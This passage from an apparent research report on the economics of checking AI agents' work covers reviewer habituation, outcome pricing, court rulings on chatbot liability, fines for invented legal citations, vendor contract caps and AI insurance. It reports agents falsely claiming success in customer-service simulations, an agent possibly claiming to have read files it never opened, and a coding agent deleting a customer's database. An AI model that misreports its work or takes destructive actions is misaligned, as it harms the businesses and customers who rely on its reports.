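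Agarwal and colleagues also found that checking became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of accepted pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests from people. This is better evidence of growing caution than the VentureBeat surveys, because it records what developers did and covers more than half a year. But it concerns public projects, and companies may behave differently.

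A project can review more of its agents' work while each reviewer becomes less strict. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents during seven months of 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the first tenth with the last:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
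|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for people's work fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient toward everyone. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who have seen many acceptable changes begin to approve them by reflex. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

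But the agents may also have improved, and the study doesn't measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely gained confidence would have approved more but commented as much as before. This argument is weak, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), tested whether reviewers were becoming careless. If they were, their comments should have become lazier before approvals rose. Approvals did rise with experience, but the comments didn't deteriorate as predicted.

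When faults take months to appear, reviewers can reasonably come to trust an agent more than they should. The median fault in Patel and colleagues' sample took 88 days to repair, so many reviewers in a seven-month study would have formed their opinion of an agent before its early mistakes appeared. Having seen few faults, they would then check less, which would cause them to miss some of the later ones.

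### What checking costs, and who pays

AI-generated code goes through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Pull requests from four of the five agents that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied also drew more comments on average than people's, with the largest difference for Devin. AI reviewers may explain why agents' pull requests draw more comments even though the finding above is that people comment less on them. In Duma and colleagues' data, AI reviewers wrote 72% of the comments on agents' pull requests and 56% of those on people's.

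Senior staff do some of the work of checking AI output. In a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development projects, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Businesses pay for this work through salaries, not through fees to a vendor. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Extra checking could be one reason for the drop, but so could a change in who answered or in what developers compare their current work with.

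A business can save those hours by letting AI do the review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests. Projects accepted 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The gap doesn't prove that AI reviews are worse, because people may choose to review changes they already expect to accept. The paper also examined the comments on 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that projects closed without accepting. In 60% of these, no more than three in ten comments were useful enough to act on. Developers who have to sort through the rest save less time than AI review appears to offer.

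### What businesses buy

In August, VentureBeat asked respondents which investment in reliability would grow most at their company over the next year. Human review came first with 30%, followed by monitoring of live agents with 26%, automated testing with 21%, and checks on safety and policy with 11%. Another 11% expected no increase in spending on reliability. The answers don't include amounts, but they suggest that most of these companies intend to spend more on some form of checking.

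The share that chose human review had been 31% in July. Twice as many companies as a month earlier therefore said they would keep human approval, but no more of them put human review first in their plans. Either the increase in caution only reflected who answered, or companies thought they could keep people in charge without paying for more of them.

Many products promise to make agents' work more trustworthy, but only some provide evidence that is independent of the agent and its seller:

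| Product | What it counts as | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|
| Review by staff or an outside expert | Verification | A person who answers to the buyer |
| AI code review | Verification, weaker if the models share errors | An AI model |
| Tools for testing an agent before release | Verification of the agent, not of each job | Tests the buyer chooses |
| Independent evaluation of an agent | Verification of the agent, and possibly of its honesty | The evaluator |
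| Machine-checked proof | Verification | A proof checker, using a specification the buyer accepts |
| Human review included by the seller | Part of the seller's quality, unless the buyer sees the evidence | A person who answers to the seller |
| Monitoring of whether the agent is running | Neither verification nor a substitute | Nobody |
| Outcome pricing | Substitute | Often the seller's software |
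| Performance guarantee | Substitute | Whoever measures the performance |

Many businesses use the cheaper products on this list. In VentureBeat's June survey, 17% of companies mainly tested agents with tools that AI companies supply with their own models, more than used any other type of tool, but another 17% had no dedicated tool. A vendor's tool can still check an agent's work well if the buyer writes the tests and a program can score them. The check is weaker if the vendor's model also grades the answers, because the grader and the agent may make the same mistakes.

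Companies can also spend on "monitoring" that verifies very little. *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* (2026) found that only 23% of companies ran real-time quality checks on their live agents' answers, while 51% monitored only system health, such as whether the system was running. A system-health monitor would not have detected an agent announcing refunds it had never issued. The companies seem to know that their tests are weak. When asked for the biggest flaw in them, 29% chose poor agreement with real-world results, the most common answer.

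Vendors sell AI code review separately, so its price is visible. CodeRabbit, one of the best-known products, charged $24 a month per developer in 2025 on an annual plan. For a developer who costs $100 an hour, the subscription pays for itself if it saves about 15 minutes a month. A team of ten would pay $2,880 a year, less than the $4,000 that one full human review of the 1,000-file migration would cost. Businesses that buy such a product show some demand for verification, but they don't have to value it highly to buy at this price.

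Proof checkers are even cheaper, and Lean, a widely used one, is free. Since agents increasingly write the proofs, a business that wants software proven correct would mostly pay for people to check the specification.

### Paying for outcomes

Under outcome pricing, a business pays for a finished result instead of for time, seats or computation. This seems to solve the problem of buying work the business cannot check, because it pays nothing if the agent fails. In 2023, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began charging $0.99 for each conversation resolved by its AI agent, Fin. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help.

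Under the second condition, the buyer has to trust the count. Some customers leave because they have their answer, others because they have given up or believe a false statement. Agents made false claims of success in about 6% of Advani's simulated customer-service conversations. If all of these counted as resolved, a business with 10,000 conversations would pay about $600 for work the agent had not done. Some of the misled customers would complain later, so the business could discover part of the problem, but only after angering those customers.

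Outcome pricing can also reward a false report more than other kinds of pricing do. A vendor that charges by the outcome earns its full fee if its agent hides a failure and nothing if the agent admits it, while a vendor that charges by the token earns the same either way. Outcome pricing therefore works best when someone other than the vendor can easily judge the result. For example, a business can check its bank account to see whether an agent collected overdue invoices, but if it pays for a market study, it can confirm only that it received one.

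Even with an accurate count, the seller risks only its fee. Suppose the two migration vendors each charge $1,000 and refund it if a fault appears. The vendor with a 5% fault rate expects to refund an average of $50 per migration, and the vendor with a 2.5% rate expects to refund $25. The safer vendor saves $25 per migration, compared with $1,250 if both had promised to cover the whole $50,000 loss. The refund hardly helps a buyer tell the two apart, and it covers 2% of the loss.

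Vendors' performance guarantees have the same two weaknesses. Vendors of online services commonly guarantee that the service will be available for some percentage of the month, which both sides can measure, and refund part of the fee if it isn't. To guarantee that an agent's reports are true, someone would have to check a sample of them, and the buyer would want a checker independent of both the vendor and its model. After their failures, Replit offered a refund and Anthropic offered extra usage, which were also based on what customers had paid rather than what they had lost. A business that wants cover for larger losses has to negotiate for it or buy insurance.

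### How much more would buyers pay for a reliable agent?

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which businesses choose between two equally capable agents offered at different prices, only one of which has its reports independently audited. No such experiment has been found. Several studies come close, but they tested members of the public or asked about hypothetical purchases.

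*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for agents that handle various parts of life. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee (odds ratio 1.52), but among those willing to pay, trust had no significant link with the amount. Agents for workplace and professional support had the highest median amount, $8.99 a month. If businesses behave similarly, a reputation for honesty would bring a vendor more customers but would not let it charge each of them more. However, these are answers to a questionnaire, and nobody had to pay.

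In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They could then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

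| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool succeeds as often as before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The simple calculation in the last column is only a rough guide, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. As the number of failures fell from five to one, the value of the chance rose by 20 cents but the average bid rose by only 6 cents, about 30% of what the improvement was worth by this measure. A company that reacted as weakly would offer about $375 more for the safer migration agent, rather than $1,250. The participants had also seen every failure, which someone buying an agent for long tasks cannot do.

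Two studies of quality labels reached opposite results. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to what the protection was worth in theory, and people who used the service's personalization paid even more. According to the paper, a limitation is that the label removed all doubt, which few real labels can do.

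In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Some had a plain robo-advisor, a program that invests on a customer's behalf. Others had one that a reliable agency had certified, or one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences. Neither assurance had much effect on trust or on how much people invested. The median investment was 65,000 euros with the proven program instead of 50,000, but the difference wasn't reliable. Participants' trust changed substantially when they learned whether the investment had succeeded.

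Some of the difference may be because the stakes were real in one study and imaginary in the other. The labels also gave buyers different information. Anyone can value a result like "no leak will occur", but a layperson can't easily tell what a proof about an algorithm is worth. Erlei's buyers likewise moved to honest AI sellers when they could see an objective they understood. A vendor that wants to charge for honesty may therefore do better with a promise in the buyer's terms, such as "if the report says a file was checked, it was", than with a technical certificate. The vendor would still need someone credible to back the promise.

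Business users say they want such features. In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026), Paimann, Valarini and Juhl of the business-software company SAP asked 22 software professionals at a workshop to rank what matters in an agent. The group ranked human control first, ahead of reliability and safety. The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment with 107 professionals, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The participants preferred agents that gave them more control and clearer warnings. If each agent in such an experiment also had a price, researchers could use the choices to estimate how many dollars a month an audited report is worth to a business.

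## Court rulings and contracts: who pays when an AI system is wrong

An agent's mistake can cost a business money in two ways. The business may suffer the loss itself and try to recover it from the vendor, or the mistake may harm the business's own customers, who then claim against it. In both cases, liability puts a price on the error. On average, whoever is liable can expect to pay

damages × chance that the victim notices the error, brings a claim and wins.

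Outside the laboratory markets, victims have to enforce liability themselves, so the chance in this formula can be tiny.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused to pay because another page on its site ruled out claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

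Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation.

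The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares it lists give damages of 670.88, but the tribunal made two ten-dollar arithmetic errors.) If one in a hundred misled customers pursued a claim this far, each false answer would cost the airline about eight dollars in awards on average.

Air Canada also said that its contract terms protected it, but never produced them. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

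### False statements by chatbots and search tools

A German appeals court in Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had falsely said that the company's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that the material it drew on did not contain the false claim, but the court rejected these arguments. After a complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter, which showed that it controlled the chatbot and could have done the same before the launch. Aesthetify had to pay 260 euros toward the cost of a consumer association's warning letter, and it faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros if it repeats the claims.

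According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Hamm and Air Canada decisions may show that courts in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. The Hamm court allowed an appeal, and neither case involved a large loss. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision. But a California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, though defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or somebody else's fault.

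One argument for these rulings is that companies would otherwise gain by replacing staff with unreliable software. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a company is liable for its human writers' mistakes. If it were not liable for an AI's mistakes, replacing the writers would save it both their wages and the cost of errors.

In the Hamm and Air Canada cases, the company using the chatbot paid. Google both develops and publishes its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court considered overviews that wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams, a connection that none of the cited pages made. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. It did not award damages, but it prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros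 for each violation.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that an author can still be liable for a statement that readers are able to check. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link. A vendor that sells an agent to save customers time, but expects them to verify everything it reports, is open to the same objection.

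Connor, writing for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reported that Google planned to appeal. Other German courts have taken a similar view (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for AI Overviews under competition law. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government money (OECD, 2026, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*). But in LG Berlin II (2026), a court rejected a perfume maker's request for an injunction over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents.

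### Fines for invented citations

Courts have much more experience with lawyers who file AI-written briefs without checking them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

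The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert writes that the database's founder mainly credits better AI models and tools. But the figures for recent quarters will probably rise, because some cases enter the database late. The 2026 cases add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, yet Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December. More than 200 of the older cases must have been added after that.

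The fines are usually modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 587 US entries involving lawyers as of October 12. Only 158 of these included a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 included a professional sanction. Some of the payments cover the other side's legal fees. The best-known cases show the range:

| Case | Year | Consequence for the lawyers |
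|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | 2023 | $5,000 |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky | 2025–2026 | $110,204.38 |
| Fletcher v. Experian | 2026 | $2,500 |
| Lnu v. Blanche | 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |

Judges in the last two cases said the penalty would or might have been lighter if the lawyers had been more open about the errors. Being barred from a case can also cost a lawyer more than a fine. A federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the opponent's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

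A typical fine justifies a cheap check more easily than a thorough one. Suppose a lawyer needs 90 minutes, worth $600, to read every cited case. A $3,000 fine alone makes this worthwhile only if the chance of being fined for an invented citation exceeds 20%. A $10 software search that confirms the cases exist is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 300, but it wouldn't show whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument.

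Courts fine the lawyer who signed the document, whichever tool produced the error. In one case, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher behind Westlaw. A federal appeals court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers", Vaquill reports. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools.

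Lawyers can keep trusting an AI tool even after catching its mistakes. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Seven quotations in that version were false or misrepresented the rulings they came from. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of the motion.

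### What vendors' contracts leave with the customer

None of these rulings decides a claim by a business against the vendor of its AI agent. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the law can make them pay for the loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery but spends $150, and so owes the employer $50. A software agent has no money and can't owe anything, so the customer has to absorb the loss or recover it from the vendor. Whether the customer can recover it depends largely on the contract.

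Standard contracts give customers little protection when an AI system is wrong. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's business terms disclaimed any promise that the output would be accurate and made customers responsible for evaluating it. They excluded liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and generally capped other claims at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both vendors promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, but that promise does not cover a customer whose agent makes a costly mistake or writes a false report.

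In the 1,000-file migration, a hidden fault costs the company $50,000. The cap determines how much of this the company could recover at most, and how much a vendor gains by halving the fault rate from 5% to 2.5%:

| Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Most the company could recover | Vendor's average saving per migration from the safer agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 (2% of the loss) | $25 |
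| $12,000 | $12,000 (24%) | $300 |
| $50,000 or more | $50,000 (100%) | $1,250 |

The figures assume that the customer finds and proves every fault, that the whole loss counts as direct, and that the accuracy disclaimer doesn't defeat the claim. A large customer could in principle recover its whole loss under the cap, but the disclaimer is a bigger obstacle than the cap because the customer has to show that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty.

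Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. They sell the same model to a student and to a bank, and they can't know how much either would lose from a mistake. If they had to cover every loss, they would raise prices for everyone, and customers with little at stake would subsidize those with a lot. A customer also knows what it could lose and can decide what to check. Large customers can negotiate higher caps, and some courts refuse to enforce the harshest terms. German courts, for example, often strike out standard clauses that exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses.

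Customers often can't tell which agent is safer, so the party with the most control over an agent's honesty bears little of the cost when it is dishonest. If customers could tell, they would pay more for the safer agent, and it would matter less who pays for an agent's mistakes.

The company using the agent, by contrast, has more reason to check the work if its own customers can hold it liable. In the example of the rounding error that overcharges customers, if refunds raise the company's share of the harm from 10% to 40%, the best number of files to check at random rises from zero to about 95. The cap still leaves the vendor with little reason to make the agent more honest.

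### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run online, but exempts non-commercial free and open-source software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

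These rules would help customers prove that an agent caused a fault, but most business customers cannot use them. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Someone might have a claim if an AI agent deleted their family photographs, but PocketOS would not have one for its customers' bookings, which its agent deleted. The directive also does not cover the $50,000 loss from the migration, because it is a purely financial loss to a business. But if the faulty code ran in a medical device and injured a patient, the patient could claim against the device's manufacturer, and possibly against the maker of the defective software component.

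A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have been more useful to businesses. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that someone's fault had caused a harmful output. Both companies and individuals could have used it, but only for claims outside a contract. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

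For now, the firm that deploys an agent bears most of the cost of commercial errors. The developer pays if it publishes the false statement itself, as Google did, if its software causes a kind of harm that the directive covers, or if it has agreed to contract terms that are more favorable to the deploying firm.

### Errors nobody detects

Victims can claim only for errors they know about. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and discovered the mistake when Air Canada refused the refund. The German publisher could search for its own name, and opposing lawyers have a reason to check citations. But often only the customer reads an agent's report on a private migration. Even in the courts, the number of undetected errors is unknown, and Charlotin's database is not meant to track every fake citation.

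A law can address errors nobody would notice by requiring someone to check for them. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the appeals court required the sanctioned firm to certify its use of AI for two years, while another federal appeals court considered such a rule for all lawyers and decided against it, according to Vaquill. These rules create demand for verification even when the risk of a fine is small. But a certificate is still only the lawyer's word, and a court is unlikely to learn that it is false until somebody looks up the citations.

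## Insurance against errors by AI systems

A business that can't recover its losses from a vendor can buy insurance against them. Some people in the industry expect insurers to encourage verification as well as pay claims. An insurer loses money when an agent fails, so it has a reason to test the agent or charge less to customers who check the agent's work. This might lead to verification that the customers wouldn't have bought themselves.

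Many businesses already have some cover for an agent's mistakes because their ordinary policies don't mention AI. Insurers never priced this risk. In March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents came from this "silent" cover, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents and gains if businesses buy separate AI policies. Some insurers now exclude AI from ordinary policies, while others sell affirmative cover, which explicitly includes losses from AI errors.

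### Policies that exclude AI

In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, released generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick explains that the broader version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The narrower version, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. It defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code, so it would apply to a coding agent.

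These exclusions make little difference to a company with a faulty migration, because general liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses. Professional liability policies cover clients' financial losses from poor work, but the US insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for two kinds that protect managers. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. A software contractor with this exclusion would probably not be covered if a client sued over an agent's rounding error. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (2025) asks whether policyholders, or even insurers, can tell which systems count as AI under such clauses.

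The trade magazine Rough Notes reported that AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE have also developed restrictions. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, cites research by the broker Willis, which found that professional liability insurers moved during 2025 from policies that did not mention AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. It is still unclear how many policies contain the Verisk wording. A lawyer told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication.

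### What the new policies pay for

Armilla sells AI insurance on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Its liability policy covers claims by customers and other outsiders, including those over an agent's wrong decisions or misuse of tools. In January, Armilla (2026) raised the maximum cover to $25 million per organization. In February, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, which combines this policy with Chaucer's cover for cyberattacks and failures of technology services. According to Chaucer's announcement, the AI part pays when an AI system causes the loss and "no cyber event has occurred", and rules set in advance determine how to divide losses that involve both.

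According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the German reinsurer Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018. One version of its product, aiSure, compensates a business without a lawsuit when the business's own AI performs worse than agreed. Another backs a vendor's guarantee to its customers, and a third covers lawsuits, such as those over discrimination. The Royal Gazette reported that the insurer Mosaic offers up to 15 million euros of cover with aiSure and sets the accuracy target separately for each AI system.

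In March 2026, Munich Re's subsidiary HSB announced insurance for small businesses against errors by AI systems. Other insurers will add it to their policies once regulators approve it. It would pay, for example, if a shop's chatbot wrote faulty instructions for installing a dishwasher and a customer's house flooded.

| Product | What triggers payment | What it leaves out | Limit | Tests beforehand |
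|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | An outsider's claim or a regulator's investigation | The policyholder's own losses from bad work | $25 million | Independent certification of the AI system |
| Vanguard AI | The same for AI errors; breaches and outages under the cyber part | AI errors that involve a cyber event, from the AI part | $25 million or more for AI, $10 million for cyber | Certification of the model |
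| aiSure | Performance below the agreed level, or a lawsuit | Errors within the agreed level, in the performance versions | 15 million euros through Mosaic | The development process and past performance |
| HSB | A lawsuit over injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury | Purely financial losses from bad work | Not announced | None announced |
| AIUC-backed policy for the voice company ElevenLabs | Harm from an agent, such as wrong information to a customer | Not announced | Not announced | 5,835 tests |

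The published descriptions don't include full lists of exclusions, so a buyer has to read the policy itself.

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, so a high policy limit doesn't help a customer whose contract leaves it with the loss. If a vendor's contract caps its liability at $1,000, a $25 million policy still pays at most $1,000 toward a $50,000 loss from a faulty migration. For the insurance to pay more, the vendor has to promise the customer more, as it would in a warranty, and the policy has to cover that promise. Armilla suggests that vendors ask their brokers whether ordinary technology policies exclude such guarantees.

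### Who tests the agents

AIUC writes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs. An auditor examines the vendor's controls and documents each year, and AIUC tests the agent itself at least once a quarter. ElevenLabs announced that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before it became the first company with an insurance policy based on the AIUC-1 certificate. The tests imitated known failures, such as false answers and attempts to manipulate an agent with malicious instructions.

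Cursor, the maker of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, also has a certificate. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras describes several thousand scenarios that tested whether the agent would reveal secrets, write insecure code or delete data. These tests are useful for a company in PocketOS's position. But Moras mentions no test of whether the agent reports truthfully on finished work, and an agent that refuses every dangerous command could still claim to have read files it never opened.

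The standard does address false answers. According to Trout and colleagues, it requires outside evaluations and safeguards such as filters that check whether the sources support an answer. It also sets scores that agents must reach, unlike the three other AI standards and frameworks they compare it with. Trout and colleagues disclose that three of them work for AIUC.

Security specialist Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the vendor chooses both the agent to be certified and the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives AIUC a better incentive than an ordinary certifier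 has, but the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and only covers failures that lead to claims.

### How to price an agent's mistakes

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set premiums from test results and usage data, adjust them for the system's safeguards and the customer's industry, and add a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once. The 1,000-file migration shows how this might work, with invented figures for the policy:

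1. The insurer estimates the expected loss. Tests suggest a 5% chance of a fault that costs $50,000, or $2,500 per migration.
2. It subtracts what the customer will bear. If the policy covers 90% of a loss, $2,250 remains.
3. It allows for faults that never lead to a claim. If the customer discovers and proves every fault, the figure stays at $2,250.
4. It adjusts for safeguards. If the company compares last month's invoices in the old and new systems, which catches 90% of faults, the figure falls to $225.
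5. It adds its costs and profit. If claims make up 65% of premiums, the premium is about $3,460 without the comparison and $350 with it.
6. It adds a charge for the risk that many customers claim at the same time.

The policy costs more than the average loss, as insurance normally does. A large company might prefer to bear the risk itself, while a small firm might buy the policy if a $50,000 loss would ruin it. Either way, a $100 comparison that cuts the premium by more than $3,000 is a bargain, provided the insurer knows about the comparison and trusts the result.

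The first estimate of the claim rate is the hardest. Under a traditional actuarial rule, an insurer needs 1,082 claims before it relies fully on its own data, which is usually enough to estimate the rate to within 5%. At a 5% fault rate, collecting that many claims would take about 21,600 migrations. The records are often poor as well. The actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that it can be difficult to reconstruct what an agent did and why, and that the same agent can behave differently on different occasions.

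Agents also change too quickly for insurers to accumulate useful claims data. If the length of task agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold during a one-year policy. Customers then delegate different work to different models, so last year's claims are little help in predicting next year's.

Insurers have managed with little data before. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' engineers inspected each plant, and regular tests of agents could play a similar role. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the risk of each job from the customer, the task and the record of the agent's actions.

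Tests help less with errors that affect many customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 migrations a year, collects $34.6 million in premiums and expects to pay $22.5 million in claims. At a fault rate of 5%, it expects 500 faults, and if they are independent it will rarely see more than 550. But if a model update raises the rate to 20% for a quarter of the customers, the insurer must pay for 375 more faults. Claims then rise to $39.4 million, more than the insurer collected in premiums.

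According to Trout and colleagues, insurers now handle this risk with limits in the tens of millions of dollars and with exclusions, for example for widespread outages at a model provider. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from upstream model failures more generally until insurers can price them. That would protect insurers but exclude much of what customers want to insure. To apply such an exclusion fairly, an insurer needs logs that show whether the model or the customer's software caused the error. Insurance could therefore increase demand for good records, even if nobody uses them to check the work before a claim.

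The insurers appear to have published no premiums, sales figures or paid claims for these products. The best evidence of demand is a 2025 survey of about 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, though the survey didn't commit them to buying anything. Armilla says that large companies now require AI insurance from their suppliers, but it profits if others believe this.

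### Would insurers pay for verification?

Insurance by itself gives a customer less reason to check, an effect economists call moral hazard. If insurance covered 90% of the company's loss in the migration example, the company would do best not to check a random sample of files at all. An insurer can counter this by making the check a condition of the policy, or by offering a discount for checking that exceeds its cost.

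Whether that pays depends on how many faults turn into claims. The table shows how much the insurer saves on the migration if the company reviews 180 random files, which costs $720 and catches 86% of faults, or makes the $100 invoice comparison:

| Share of faults that lead to a claim | Expected payout without a check | Saving from the file sample | Saving from the invoice comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
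| 100% | $2,250 | $1,935 | $2,025 |
| 10% | $225 | $194 | $203 |
| 1% | $23 | $19 | $20 |

The insurer would pay for the sample check only if more than 37% of faults led to claims, and for the comparison check only if more than 5% did. Like a vendor that worries about its reputation, an insurer therefore has little reason to pay to find faults that go unnoticed.

Liability policies make the problem worse, because the insurer loses nothing until the people harmed notice the fault and file a claim. Checking work before delivery saves the insurer money by preventing claims, but checking it afterward can lead to claims over faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

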